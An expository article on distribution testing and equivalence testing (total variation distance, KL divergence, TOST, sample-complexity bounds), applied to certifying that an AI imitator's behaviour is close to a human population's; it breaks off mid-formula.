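# Testing whether two distributions are equal, and what it takes to certify that a model is close to a human one

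## Distributions, samples and the distance between a model and people

Distribution testing is the study of what one can learn about a probability distribution from a limited number of random samples. The typical task is to decide whether an unknown distribution equals a second one or differs from it by a substantial amount. The second distribution may be fully specified or known only through samples. Statisticians have worked on these questions since Karl Pearson introduced the χ² test in 1900. Computer scientists took them up a century later, when Goldreich and Ron needed a way to check whether a random walk on a graph had spread out evenly. Batu and colleagues then studied how to tell from samples whether two unknown distributions are equal.

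Canonne (2022), in *Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing*, notes that the newer work limits both kinds of error from the start and gives guarantees for a finite number of samples, whereas classical theory mostly describes the limit as that number grows. Canonne (2020), in *A Survey on Distribution Testing*, notes that the newer work also concentrates on cases with few samples relative to the number of possible outcomes.

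One possible use of such a test is to check an imitator, a model trained to produce what a human demonstrator would produce in the same situation. Some proposed designs for safe AI rely on imitation, because a system that only does what a person might have done in its place should be about as dangerous as that person. Cohen and Hutter (2021) formalize this idea in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator for help. They prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, its probability stays bounded when the imitator acts instead, while the requests for help quickly become rare.

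That guarantee comes from the way the learner works. A model built some other way has no such proof, so anyone who wants similar assurance has to compare its behaviour with that of people. The goal is a certificate, which is a statement that the distance between model and people is below some ε, made by a procedure that wrongly issues it with probability at most δ.

### What counts as a sample

Suppose we have a set of situations, say ten thousand written prompts, and a rule for picking one at random. To get a human sample, we pick a prompt, pick a person at random from the chosen population, and record their answer. To get a model sample, we pick a prompt by the same rule, give it to the model, and record its output. Each procedure defines a probability distribution over the same set of outcomes, where each outcome is a prompt and an answer.

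The human distribution includes disagreement between people. If 30% of the population would respond to a prompt with a question, that kind of response has probability 0.30, even if each person's own response would never vary. A faithful imitator of the population therefore has to reproduce the spread of answers rather than always give the most popular one.

The theory assumes independent draws. In Canonne's survey, the source returns each outcome with a fixed probability, regardless of earlier draws. Ten answers from one person are not ten independent samples of a population, and neither are ten answers from people who conferred. The model must likewise answer each prompt with no memory of earlier ones.

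The result of a test also depends on which system the tester samples. In *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) treat a language model as a distribution over texts and observe that two services running identical weights can have noticeably different distributions. Batching of requests, low-level numerical routines and quantization (storing numbers at lower precision to save money) can all shift the output. So a certificate covers a model as served, with its settings, and may not hold for the same weights on another company's machines.

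The letter n stands for the number of possible outcomes. If a researcher sorts the answers to a single prompt into four categories, n is 4. If the outcome is the complete text, n can be enormous, because L positions with up to K possible tokens (words or word fragments) at each allow up to K^L different texts.

A fixed set of prompts doesn't capture how an early mistake can change what happens later. Cohen and Hutter study an environment that never resets, where one such mistake can lead to completely different events. An evaluator who cares about these effects can treat a whole interaction as the outcome, but then each sample, human or model, requires a whole interaction.

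### Total variation distance

Suppose a caller asks a help-desk worker to reset a password without the usual identity check. The worker can respond in one of four ways. The figures below are invented.

| Answer | People | Model | Model minus people | Overlap (smaller of the two) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.50 |
| Ask a further question | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.25 |
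| Pass the call to a supervisor | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| Reset the password | 0.05 | 0.10 | +0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.85 |

An event is any set of answers, such as "refuses" or "refuses or resets". The total variation distance, TV for short, is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event. To find that event, collect every answer the model gives more often than people do. Here those are refusing and resetting, with probability 0.70 for the model and 0.55 for people, so the distance is 0.15. Adding up the sizes of all four differences and halving the total gives the same number. With p for people and q for the model,

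TV(p, q) = max over events S of [q(S) − p(S)] = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|.

The sum without the ½ is the ℓ1 distance, which many papers use instead. TV ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common. It measures differences between probabilities rather than their ratios. For example, the model in the table resets the password twice as often as people do, but the two probabilities differ by only 0.05.

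With many prompts, the overall distance is the average of the distances on each prompt, weighted by how often the prompt comes up. If a model matches people exactly on 99 of 100 equally likely prompts and shares no answers with them on the last, its overall distance from them is 0.01.

TV also measures how well a judge can guess the source of a single answer. Suppose the judge is equally likely to see a human answer or a model answer. The best strategy is to say "model" after a refusal or a reset and "human" otherwise. The judge is then right about 70% of the model's answers and 45% of the human ones, or 57.5% overall. This is 7.5 points better than blind guessing, and that gain is half the TV distance. Canonne states the general rule that the rate of mistaking human answers for the model's and the rate of mistaking the model's answers for human ones add up to at least 1 − TV. The strategy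 above reaches that minimum, since its two error rates are 0.55 and 0.30, which sum to 0.85. This limit applies only to a single answer. Testing is possible because a judge who sees many answers from the same source can do better.

TV is also the smallest possible chance that the two answers differ when human and model answers are produced in pairs. The answers in a pair can be linked in any way, as long as the human answers on their own still follow the human distribution and the model's answers follow the model's. Probabilists call such a pairing a coupling. Valiant and Wootters (2025) prove this result in *Mixing Times, Strong Stationary Times, and Coupling*, using the overlaps in the last column of the table to construct the coupling.

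With probability 0.85, we draw one answer in proportion to the overlaps and assign it to both sides. With the remaining probability of 0.15, we draw the human answer from those people give more often than the model (a question one time in three, a supervisor two times in three) and the model's answer from those it gives more often than people (a refusal two times in three, a reset one time in three). This reproduces the frequencies in both columns, and the two answers differ 15% of the time. No scheme can make them differ less often, because the probability that both sides give a particular answer is at most the smaller of their two probabilities for that answer.

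Canonne lists several reasons for preferring TV to other measures. TV obeys the triangle inequality, so if version A of a model is within 0.10 of people and version B is within 0.05 of version A, then B is within 0.15 of people. Processing the answers cannot increase the distance. For any grader that scores each answer between 0 and 1, the average scores of the model and people differ by at most the TV distance.

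Processing can reduce the distance, though, sometimes drastically. Suppose the model in the table opens every reply with "Certainly" and no person ever does. The distance between the model's answers and people's is 0.15 when the answers are sorted into four categories, but 1 when they are compared as full texts, because a judge can always tell them apart by the first word. Certifying that the categories are close therefore doesn't show that the texts are close, and the developer and the auditor have to agree on what counts as an outcome before they start.

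### KL divergence

Machine-learning practitioners more often report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence from model to people is the average of ln(q(x)/p(x)) over answers x drawn from the model. It is zero when the two distributions are equal, but it has no upper limit, and swapping the distributions usually changes its value.

For the table, the KL divergence is about 0.08 from model to people and 0.09 from people to model. Suppose the 5% of people who reset the password refuse instead, so that nobody resets it. The TV distance is still 0.15, but the KL divergence from model to people is now infinite, because the model sometimes gives an answer with human probability zero, which puts a zero in the denominator of the ratio inside the logarithm. We cannot tell from a finite sample whether this has happened, since an answer missing from the human sample may be impossible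 or only rare. Price and colleagues give everyday causes of such mismatches, such as one service choosing among the 20 most likely next tokens and another among the top 30, or a filter that removes swear words.

KL remains popular because the divergence between two distributions over texts is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, a decomposition that TV lacks. By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so a small KL divergence guarantees a small TV distance, but a small TV distance doesn't guarantee a small KL divergence, as the infinite value above shows.

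### Three promises

A tester takes samples and outputs "accept" or "reject". Its user chooses ε, the distance it must detect, and δ, the maximum allowed probability of a wrong verdict. Two distributions are ε-far if their distance is at least ε. The three standard problems differ in what the tester is given and when it must accept.

| Problem | What the tester has | Accepts, with probability at least 1 − δ, if | Rejects, with probability at least 1 − δ, if | No promise if |
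|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity testing | A full description of one distribution, samples from the other | TV = 0 | TV ≥ ε | 0 < TV < ε |
| Closeness testing | Samples from both | TV = 0 | TV ≥ ε | 0 < TV < ε |
| Tolerant testing | Either of the above | TV ≤ ε1 | TV ≥ ε2 | ε1 < TV < ε2 |

Nobody has a full description of how people answer, so comparing a model with people is a closeness problem unless the evaluator can read the model's exact probabilities. In that case, the model's distribution is the known one. The sample size in closeness testing usually counts draws from each source, as in the definition in *Private Distribution Testing with Heterogeneous Constraints* (2023), so the total is twice the stated figure.

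The accepting condition goes by the name of completeness and the rejecting condition by that of soundness, for instance in *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (2017). A certificate gets its force from soundness, since this is what keeps a far-off model from passing. Soundness alone is cheap: a procedure that rejects everything has it perfectly, without looking at a single sample. Completeness is what makes the procedure useful to a developer with a good model. (Which side should have to prove its case when the data are thin is a separate matter.)

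Any verdict is valid in the last column of the table. The help-desk model is at distance 0.15, so a closeness tester with ε = 0.10 has to reject it. With ε = 0.20, the tester can accept it, reject it, or change its verdict from one run to the next, and still meet its guarantee. The same is true for a far better imitator at distance 0.001.

For imitators this is a serious gap, because no trained model will match a human population exactly. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, make the same complaint about testing in general: models are misspecified, measurements imprecise and datasets contaminated, so exact equality is an unrealistic thing to ask for. Tolerant testing answers it by requiring acceptance up to ε1. With ε1 = 0.15 and ε2 = 0.25 the help-desk model has to pass. An undecided zone remains between the two thresholds, and it can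 be narrowed but not removed. (Canonne, Jain and colleagues state their thresholds in ℓ1 distance, so halving them gives TV.)

### Orders of magnitude

The sample complexity of a problem is the smallest number of samples that suffices to solve it, and theorems nearly always give it only up to a constant factor. A quantity is "of order f(n)", written Θ(f(n)), if it lies between a·f(n) and b·f(n) for all large enough n, where a and b are fixed positive numbers. O(f(n)) gives only the upper bound, and Ω(f(n)) only the lower one. A tilde over any of these symbols means that the bound omits logarithmic factors as well.

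The dropped constants can be large. Many theorems fix the error probability δ at 1/3, which is far too high for a safety decision. The standard remedy is to repeat the test on fresh samples and take the majority verdict, which requires on the order of log(1/δ) repetitions. For δ = 0.01, ln(1/δ) is about 4.6, but five runs are too few, because if each is wrong a third of the time, the majority is still wrong about one time in five. The procedure that Canonne proves correct uses 18 ln(1/δ) runs, or 83, and the order notation omits the factor of 18. A sample budget worked out from such a formula is therefore only a rough estimate. If it comes to ten thousand samples, the real requirement could be a few thousand or a few hundred thousand.

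These figures also describe the worst case, the hardest distributions with n outcomes. A particular model and population may be easier to compare, but an evaluator needs a reason to believe that before choosing a smaller sample.

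## Why failing to find a difference does not show similarity

Suppose an evaluator gives a model and a group of people the same forty prompts, runs a standard significance test and gets a p-value of 0.40. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no true difference, so at 0.40 the data are unsurprising if the model matches people. They may be just as unsurprising if the model is ten percentage points worse, because forty prompts are too few to tell the two cases apart.

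Researchers often treat a non-significant result as proof that there is no difference. According to a 2026 announcement by the University of Oxford, about 50% of papers and conference presentations contain this mistake. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

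A significance test starts from a default assumption, the null hypothesis, which the evaluator rejects only if the data would be surprising under it. In a difference test, the default is that the two distributions are equal, while in an equivalence test, it is that they differ by at least a margin, the largest difference the evaluator declared acceptable before seeing the data.

| | Difference test | Equivalence test |
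|---|---|---|
| Default | Model and people are the same | They differ by at least the margin |
| What enough data can show | They differ | They differ by less than the margin |
| Result when data are scarce | No difference found | Similarity not shown |
| Error limited to 5% | Announcing a difference when there is none | Announcing similarity when the difference is as large as the margin |
| Who gains from scarce data | The developer of a poor model | Whoever wants to keep the model off the market |

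*Seeking evidence of absence* (Bilinski and Hatfield, 2018) compares the usual default, assuming no difference until the data show one, to the presumption of innocence in an American criminal court, where the prosecution must prove guilt. That is a good rule for deciding whether to punish someone, but a poor one for deciding whether a system is safe to release.

Foresters ran into the same problem when they checked growth models against measurements of real trees. Robinson and Froese (2004) point out in *Model validation using equivalence tests* that when equality is the default, a test with low power, meaning little chance of detecting a real difference, is more likely to validate a model. Collecting less data therefore improves a model's chance of passing. Robinson, Duursma and Marshall (2005) argue in *A regression-based equivalence test for model validation* that more data should instead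 make it easier to validate a useful model.

### Two one-sided tests

The standard equivalence test, TOST (two one-sided tests), comes from drug regulation. The maker of a generic pill has to show bioequivalence, meaning that the pill delivers about as much of the active ingredient into the blood as the original. Schuirmann (1987) worked out the test's properties at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*. The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* traces the underlying idea to Hodges and Lehmann, who proposed in 1954 to test whether two means differ by less than the smallest difference of practical interest.

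The steps are as follows, for a 5% error rate and a large sample.

1. Fix the margin.
2. Estimate the gap between the two averages, and its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample.
3. Test the claim that the true gap is at or below minus the margin. Reject it if (gap + margin) / standard error is at least 1.645.
4. Test the claim that the true gap is at or above plus the margin. Reject it if (margin − gap) / standard error is at least 1.645.
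5. Declare equivalence only if both claims fall.

Small samples call for a slightly larger number than 1.645, from the t distribution.

Rearranging steps 3 and 4 gives a simpler rule, which is to reject both claims exactly when the ordinary 90% confidence interval (gap ± 1.645 standard errors) lies inside the margins. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests leaves 5% in one tail. The evaluator doesn't need to correct for running two tests, because the true gap cannot be beyond both margins at once. At most one of the two claims is therefore true, and the evaluator can falsely declare equivalence only by rejecting that one, which happens at most 5% of the time.

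Before TOST, drug companies commonly used what Schuirmann calls the power approach. They ran a difference test, and if the result was not significant, they checked that the test would have had an estimated 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the margin. This check screens out studies that are too small to detect such a difference, but the approach can still reject a study for being more precise. With a margin of 20 units and a small study, an observed difference of 10 with a standard error of 6 passes. The same difference with a standard error of 2 fails because it is statistically significant. Under TOST, the first study fails because it cannot rule out a difference of 20, and the second passes because it can.

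The power approach also doesn't keep the error rate at 5%. Schuirmann calculates that a drug right at the margin can have a 6% chance of passing in a study of about 12 people, and that this chance rises towards 20% as studies get larger.

Attempts to make TOST less strict can also go wrong. A rival procedure by Hauck and Anderson uses the difference between the two one-sided p-values, while TOST uses the larger one. Schuirmann imagines a study with p-values of 0.44 and 0.40, which are far too high to rule out a large gap in either direction. The rival procedure gives 0.04, which is low enough to conclude equivalence. Schuirmann thinks an inadequate study should have no chance of passing.

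### An example with 1,000 and 10,000 items

Suppose an evaluator puts each of 1,000 requests to the model and to a randomly chosen person, and a grader marks every answer as acceptable or not. The marks differ on 100 requests. On 55 of these only the model's answer is acceptable, and on 45 only the person's, so the model's pass rate is 1 percentage point higher. The evaluator has set a margin of 2 points.

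Each request scores +1 if only the model passes, −1 if only the person passes, and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.01. The standard deviation is close to the square root of 0.10, or 0.316, and dividing it by the square root of 1,000 gives a standard error of 0.01, or 1 percentage point. Suppose the evaluator had used 10,000 requests and seen the same percentages.

| | 1,000 items | 10,000 items |
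|---|---|---|
| Observed gap | 1 point | 1 point |
| Standard error | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 95% interval | −0.96 to 2.96 | 0.38 to 1.62 |
| Difference shown (interval excludes 0)? | No | Yes |
| 90% interval | −0.64 to 2.64 | 0.48 to 1.52 |
| Equivalence shown (interval inside ±2)? | No | Yes |

With 1,000 items, the evaluator finds neither a significant difference nor evidence of equivalence, so the result is inconclusive. With 10,000 items, both tests succeed, and the results are compatible because the model differs from people by less than the margin. The other two combinations, a difference without equivalence and equivalence without a difference, can also occur, and Lakens recommends running both tests to tell the four cases apart.

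Pairing the model's and the people's answers to the same requests greatly reduces the data needed. If they had answered separate sets, with pass rates near 50%, the variance of the gap would have been five times as large.

### How many items to plan for

Let α be the allowed chance of declaring equivalence when the gap is as large as the margin, and β the allowed chance of failing to declare it when the true gap is zero. The number of pairs needed is approximately

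m = ((z₁₋α + z₁₋β/₂) × sd / margin)²,

where sd is the standard deviation of the paired scores and z with subscript p is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Lakens gives the version for two separate groups, each of which needs twice this number for the same ratio of sd to margin.

The β/2 appears because both tests have to reject. TOST succeeds when the estimate falls within a band around zero whose edges are z₁₋α standard errors inside the margins. If the true gap is zero, the estimate is as likely to fall above the band as below it. To keep the total chance of a miss at β, the chance on each side must be β/2.

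In the example, α = 0.05 and β = 0.20 give 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.927, and the formula comes to about 2,140 items. Someone who used β instead of β/2 would plan for about 1,550 items and have a 60% chance of success, not 80%. A difference test with an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2 points needs about 1,960 items, so changing the default requires roughly 9% more items. Halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed.

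Assuming a zero gap is optimistic. If the model's true pass rate is 1 point above people's, which is half the margin, the test needs about 6,200 items for an 80% chance of success. If the true gap equals the margin, the chance of success stays at 5% however many items are used, as it should.

### From one number to a whole distribution

A pass rate is the probability of a single event, while total variation distance is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the two distributions. In the earlier help-desk example, the probability that the worker either refuses or passes the call to a supervisor is 0.65 for both people and the model. With enough data, an equivalence test on that event would succeed, even though the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.15.

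Freitag, Czado and Munk (2007), in *A nonparametric test for similarity of marginals*, prove that a summary statistic once popular in drug studies has the same weakness. The statistic is the probability that a random value from one distribution exceeds a random value from the other. It is ½ when the distributions are identical, but also when they are bell curves with the same centre and different widths. Suppose a grader scores answers for riskiness, and the human and model scores form bell curves with the same centre, but the model's is three times as wide. The statistic is still ½, even though 32% of the model's answers score more than three human standard deviations from the centre, compared with 0.3% of the human answers.

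Munk and Czado (1998), in *Nonparametric validation of similar distributions and assessment of goodness of fit*, built an equivalence test that compares whole distributions using a trimmed Mallows distance. With two samples of equal size, one sorts each from smallest to largest, pairs the values of equal rank, drops a fixed share at both ends so that outliers don't dominate, and takes the square root of the average squared gap. The null hypothesis is that the true distance exceeds a margin fixed in advance. Freitag and colleagues extended the test to paired data, such as measurements on patients who take both drugs, and estimated the sampling error by repeatedly resampling the data. They remark that showing similarity is often mathematically simpler than testing for equality. Their normal approximation requires a true distance above zero, which is always the case when the distance equals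 the margin.

This work has two limitations for anyone who wants a certificate in total variation distance. Its error rates are guaranteed only in the limit of large samples, not for any particular sample size. It also uses the Mallows distance, which depends on how far apart the values are, so it requires numerical outcomes and can differ greatly from the total variation distance. If every human reply took 10 seconds and every model reply took 10.01, the Mallows distance would be 0.01 seconds and the total variation distance would be 1. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) includes tests based on another measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of many functions of the data. A small maximum mean discrepancy doesn't guarantee a small total variation distance either.

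Changing the default may require little change to the calculation. *The Perturbed Variation* (2012) gives two tests for a distance that ignores small shifts in the values. To show that the distance is above a threshold θ, we need an estimate above θ + t, where t allows for sampling error. To show that it is below θ, we need an estimate below θ − t. An estimate between these values shows neither.

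*Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* (Hore and Barber, 2026) describes the general method for certifying similarity. The analyst uses the data to compute an upper bound on the distance between the two distributions. This bound must be correct with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distributions are. If the bound is no larger than ε, the analyst certifies that the distance is at most ε.

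### Why a sound tester's "accept" is a certificate

The closeness testers of computer science look like difference tests at first, because they have to accept when the distributions are equal. *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* (2017) and *Tight Bounds for Equivalence Testing with Non-Adaptive Conditional Samples* (2026) add to the confusion by calling closeness testing "equivalence testing". In the 2026 paper, the null hypothesis is that the distributions are equal, but a statistician would expect the null hypothesis of an equivalence test to be that they differ.

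A tester that rejects every ε-far pair with probability at least 1 − δ is also a valid equivalence test with margin ε, with no change to the procedure. The default in such a test is that the distance between the model and people is at least ε, meaning that the pair is ε-far. If the default is true, the tester accepts with probability at most δ. The evaluator can therefore treat "accept" as a certificate that the distance is less than ε, with an error rate of at most δ when the default is true.

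Conversely, an equivalence test with error rate δ satisfies both promises of a closeness tester if it declares equivalence with probability at least 1 − δ when the distributions are equal. The two problems therefore have the same sample complexity up to constant factors, such as the 9% in the pass-rate example. For an evaluator working without the developer's help, putting the burden of proof on the claim that the model is close doesn't increase the order of the number of samples needed.

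The default matters when there are too few samples. A closeness tester meets both of its guarantees only if it gets the number of samples its theorem requires. With fewer, one guarantee may fail, and the default determines which. Suppose the evaluator in the pass-rate example has only 200 items, and the model's true gap is 2 points. A difference test misses the gap about 85% of the time. TOST never declares equivalence, because at 10% disagreement it takes nearly 700 items for the 90% interval to be narrow enough to fit inside the margins. Even a model with no true gap would fail with 200 items, and it would pass only 28% of the time with 1,000. Bilinski and Hatfield similarly argue that equivalence tests often have too little power to rule out violations large enough to matter in practice, and they suggest sensitivity analyses that may serve better. Such analyses are reasonable for a researcher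 checking a modelling assumption, but an evaluator deciding whether to issue a certificate still needs enough samples.

δ limits how often the procedure accepts a model that is ε-far. This differs from the probability that a particular certified model is bad. If developers submit a hundred models that are all ε-far, a procedure with δ = 0.05 may certify five of them, and all five certificates will be wrong.

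A closeness tester does not guarantee that a model will pass if it is close to people but not identical. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (2025) relates equivalence testing to tolerant testing, which does give that guarantee but can require many more samples.

### Objections to margins

Some critics find margins arbitrary, and no statistical formula determines how much difference is acceptable. Schuirmann says the margin should be set by experts in medicine and biopharmaceutics, "not by the statistician!" Drug regulators have long treated differences of up to 20% as unimportant, but psychologists have no such convention. Where theory and practice give no guidance, Lakens suggests that they use the smallest effect they have the resources to study reliably. With 100 people in each of two groups, that is about 0.41 standard deviations. This margin reflects what a study can achieve, but the rule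 would be a bad one for safety because an evaluator with a small budget would get a wide margin.

A difference test on a given number of items can reliably detect only gaps above some size. If no margin is stated, that size acts as the margin, though nobody has defended it. A margin of ε in total variation distance limits how much more probable any event can be with the model than with people, so people can debate the choice of ε in terms of harm. If people leak a password once in a thousand calls, ε = 0.02 allows a model to leak one almost 21 times in a thousand. Someone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to ask for a smaller ε or a separate test for password leaks.

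Choosing the margin after seeing the data is a more serious problem. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2018) describes an extreme case in which a researcher gets a 90% interval from −0.2 to 0.5 and then sets the margin at 0.51. Setting the margin this way always leads to a finding of equivalence, so the error rate is 100%. In the example with 1,000 items, a developer who saw the interval end at 2.64 could announce a margin of 3 points and claim equivalence.

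Campbell and Gustafson argue that a valid test needs a margin that doesn't depend on the data, and that fixing the margin in advance is one way to ensure this. The maker of Afrezza, an inhaled insulin, had set no margin for showing that its drug was not inferior to the comparison treatment. The FDA's reviewer applied the agency's standard margin for insulins, 0.4 percentage points of a blood-sugar measure. The upper end of the confidence interval for the difference between treatments was 0.3, and the reviewer accepted the claim because the standard margin didn't depend on the trial's results.

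Narrowing a margin after seeing the data is less suspicious than widening it. European regulators considered a drug trial with limits of 0.80 and 1.25 for the ratio of the new formulation to the old. If the 90% interval runs from 0.90 to 1.15, they allow the company to claim that narrower range, but they don't allow it to move the limits to fit an interval from 0.75 to 1.20. However, Campbell and Gustafson cite a result by Ng that when a researcher always claims the narrowest margin the data support, the chance that a second trial of the same size will confirm it approaches one half.

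A margin set in advance isn't necessarily sensible. Two large trials of ximelagatran, a drug to prevent strokes, met a margin of 2 percentage points that the researchers had set beforehand. An FDA advisory committee judged the margin too generous, and the agency, also concerned about liver damage, refused approval. Campbell and Gustafson recommend that an independent party set the margin, because researchers have an interest in the result. So does a developer whose product depends on the certificate. When a published claim of similarity gives no margin, readers can still judge the confidence interval if one is reported.

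Another objection is that exact equality is always false, so with enough data a difference test will reject it for any model, even an excellent one. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* discusses the "crud factor", the many weak, uninteresting correlations that make a zero effect implausible in large social-science datasets. This is a good argument against using a difference test to approve models. An equivalence test is still valid, because it starts by assuming a difference of at least the margin and, if it rejects that, concludes only that the difference is smaller. Hore and Barber note that no finite sample could certify exact equality, because two distributions can differ so slightly that they produce practically the same data.

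## Sample cost when one distribution is known

For a fixed error rate, identity testing takes on the order of √n/ε² samples from the unknown distribution. Estimating that distribution to within ε takes on the order of n/ε². For a million possible outcomes and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 100,000 and 100 million samples, ignoring constant factors.

Learning a distribution takes many samples because the estimate has to be accurate for every event, and n outcomes form 2^n events. Let m be the number of samples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a given event's observed frequency exceeds its true probability by more than ε is at most e^(−2mε²). To rule this out for all 2^n events with failure probability at most δ, it is enough that 2^n · e^(−2mε²) ≤ δ, which holds when m = (n ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²). In the example, that is about 35 million samples. Testing doesn't require a good estimate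 of any outcome's probability.

### Counting repeats

The simplest case is uniformity testing, where the known distribution gives each of n outcomes probability 1/n. Uniformity can be tested by counting matches, as in the birthday problem. Among 23 people there are 253 pairs, and if birthdays are uniform over 365 days, each pair matches with probability 1/365. We therefore expect 0.69 matching pairs, and the chance of at least one match is slightly above one half. Matches become more likely if some days are more common than others. Paninski's *A coincidence-based test for uniformity given very sparsely-sampled discrete data* therefore treats too many matches as evidence against uniformity.

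A repeat is a pair of samples with the same outcome. If people give outcome i with probability p_i, two independent samples form a repeat with probability Σp_i². There are about m²/2 pairs among m samples, so the expected number of repeats is about (m²/2)·Σp_i². For the uniform distribution over n outcomes, this is m²/(2n).

Suppose the distribution is ε-far from uniform, and write p_i = 1/n + a_i. The deviations a_i sum to zero, so Σp_i² = 1/n + Σa_i². Their absolute values sum to at least 2ε, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they all have the same size, 2ε/n. The probability of a coincidence is therefore at least (1 + 4ε²)/n, and we expect at least 2m²ε²/n extra repeats.

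The number of repeats also varies by chance. Under the uniform distribution its standard deviation is about m/√(2n), the square root of the expected number. Dividing the gap by this noise gives

gap / noise = 2√2 · mε² / √n.

The ratio grows in proportion to m and reaches 1 when m is about 0.35·√n/ε². The √n comes from the birthday problem, since repeats only start to appear at around √n samples. The 1/ε² appears because the excess is a fraction 4ε² of the repeats, so detecting it takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ repeats, and the number of repeats grows in proportion to m².

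With a million outcomes, ε = 0.1 and 100,000 samples, we expect 5,000 repeats if the distribution is uniform and at least 5,200 if it is 0.1-far from uniform. The standard deviation is about 71. A tester that rejects at 5,100 or more repeats makes each kind of error about 8% of the time in the hardest case.

Other distributions can be far easier to tell from uniform. If one outcome has probability 0.1 and the rest are equally likely, we expect about 50 million repeats. But uneven distributions made it harder to prove how many samples are enough, because a sample that lands on a common outcome matches many others, which makes the count noisier as well as larger. Goldreich and Ron, who introduced the test in 2000, proved only that √n/ε⁴ samples are enough, or 10 million in the example. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2016), in *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and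 Closeness*, bounded the noise more tightly and showed that the same test needs only on the order of √n/ε² samples.

Their proof is a poor guide to the number of samples actually needed, though. Its constant is 3,200 when ε is an ℓ1 distance, so its bound for the example is 80 million samples at an error rate of 1/4. That is more than twice the 35 million that suffice to learn the whole distribution.

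*Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* analyses another tester, which computes the distance between the observed frequencies and the uniform distribution and rejects if it is too large. This test works almost as well as counting repeats, even though the computed distance is a very poor estimate of the true one. With 100,000 samples and a million outcomes, about 905,000 outcomes never appear, so the computed distance is about 0.905 even if the true distance is zero. But in the hardest 0.1-far case we expect about 181 more missing outcomes than in the uniform case, and the noise is only about 65.

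### Any known distribution

A real model's answers are not equally likely. Let q_i be the model's known probability for outcome i, and X_i the number of times people give it in m samples. Pearson's χ² statistic adds up (X_i − mq_i)²/(mq_i), the squared gap between the observed and expected counts, scaled by the expected count. Modern versions subtract X_i from each squared gap:

Z = Σ [(X_i − mq_i)² − X_i] / (mq_i).

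The subtraction removes the scatter that any random count has around its mean, so the average of Z is m·Σ(p_i − q_i)²/q_i. (This is exact if the sample size is drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean m, a common device that makes the counts independent.) If people match the model, the average is zero. If they are ε-far from it, the average is at least 4mε², by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. When the two match, the standard deviation of Z is √(2n), so the ratio of gap to noise is again 2√2 · mε²/√n.

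A single outcome with very small q_i can dominate Z, because dividing by mq_i gives it enormous weight. If mq_i is one ten-millionth, seeing that outcome twice adds 20 million to Z. Canonne and colleagues describe a family of testers that replace the denominator with other scaling factors to prevent this.

Goldreich (2019), in *The uniform distribution is complete with respect to testing identity*, turns any known distribution into a uniform one. Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The first answer gets three labels, the second gets two and the third gets one. Each time a person answers, the tester picks one of that answer's labels at random. If people match the model, all six labels have probability 1/6. If they don't, the labels' distance from uniform equals the distance between people and the model.

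Most probabilities aren't such convenient fractions, so the full procedure has two steps before the labelling.

1. With probability 1/2, replace the sample with an outcome drawn uniformly from all n. This raises every known probability to at least 1/(2n) and halves the distance.
2. Round each known probability down to a multiple of 1/(6n), by sending a small share of that outcome's samples to one extra outcome. At least two thirds of the remaining distance survives.
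3. Split each outcome into labels, as in the example.

The evaluator then tests whether the labels are uniform over 6n possibilities or at least ε/3 away from uniform. The number of samples needed is still of order √n/ε², but the constant grows by a factor of 9√6, or about 22. *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2016) uses a similar idea, splitting common outcomes until the distribution is nearly flat. Goldreich's labelling requires knowing q, because q determines how many labels each answer gets.

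### Why fewer samples are not enough

Paninski shows that no test can improve on the order √n/ε² samples that counting repeats needs. The proof uses a family of distributions that are all ε-far from uniform but hard to distinguish from it.

We arrange the n outcomes in pairs and toss a fair coin for each pair to decide which member gets probability (1 + 2ε)/n and which gets (1 − 2ε)/n. Every resulting distribution is at distance exactly ε from uniform. The tester knows the pairs but not the coin tosses.

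A single sample carries no information because we don't know the coin tosses, so every outcome is equally likely to have had its probability raised or lowered. If two samples fall in the same pair of outcomes, they match with probability 1/2 under the uniform distribution and (1 + 4ε²)/2 under a tilted one, or 0.50 and 0.52 when ε = 0.1. All the evidence therefore comes from samples that share a pair, and there are about m²/n combinations of two samples that do.

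With 10,000 samples and a million outcomes, there are about 100 couples. We expect 50 of them to match in the uniform case and 52 in the tilted case, with a standard deviation of 5, so the difference is too small to detect reliably. With 100,000 samples, there are about 10,000 couples. We then expect 5,000 and 5,200 matches, with a standard deviation of 50, so the difference is four standard deviations. In general, telling a probability of 1/2 from 1/2 + 2ε² takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ couples. Since m samples from n outcomes give about m²/n couples, the test needs on the order of √n/ε² samples.

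Paninski's proof makes this precise by treating the entire list of m samples as one outcome. With the distance converted to TV, it shows that lists from the uniform distribution and lists from a randomly tilted one are themselves within

½ √(exp(16m²ε⁴/n) − 1)

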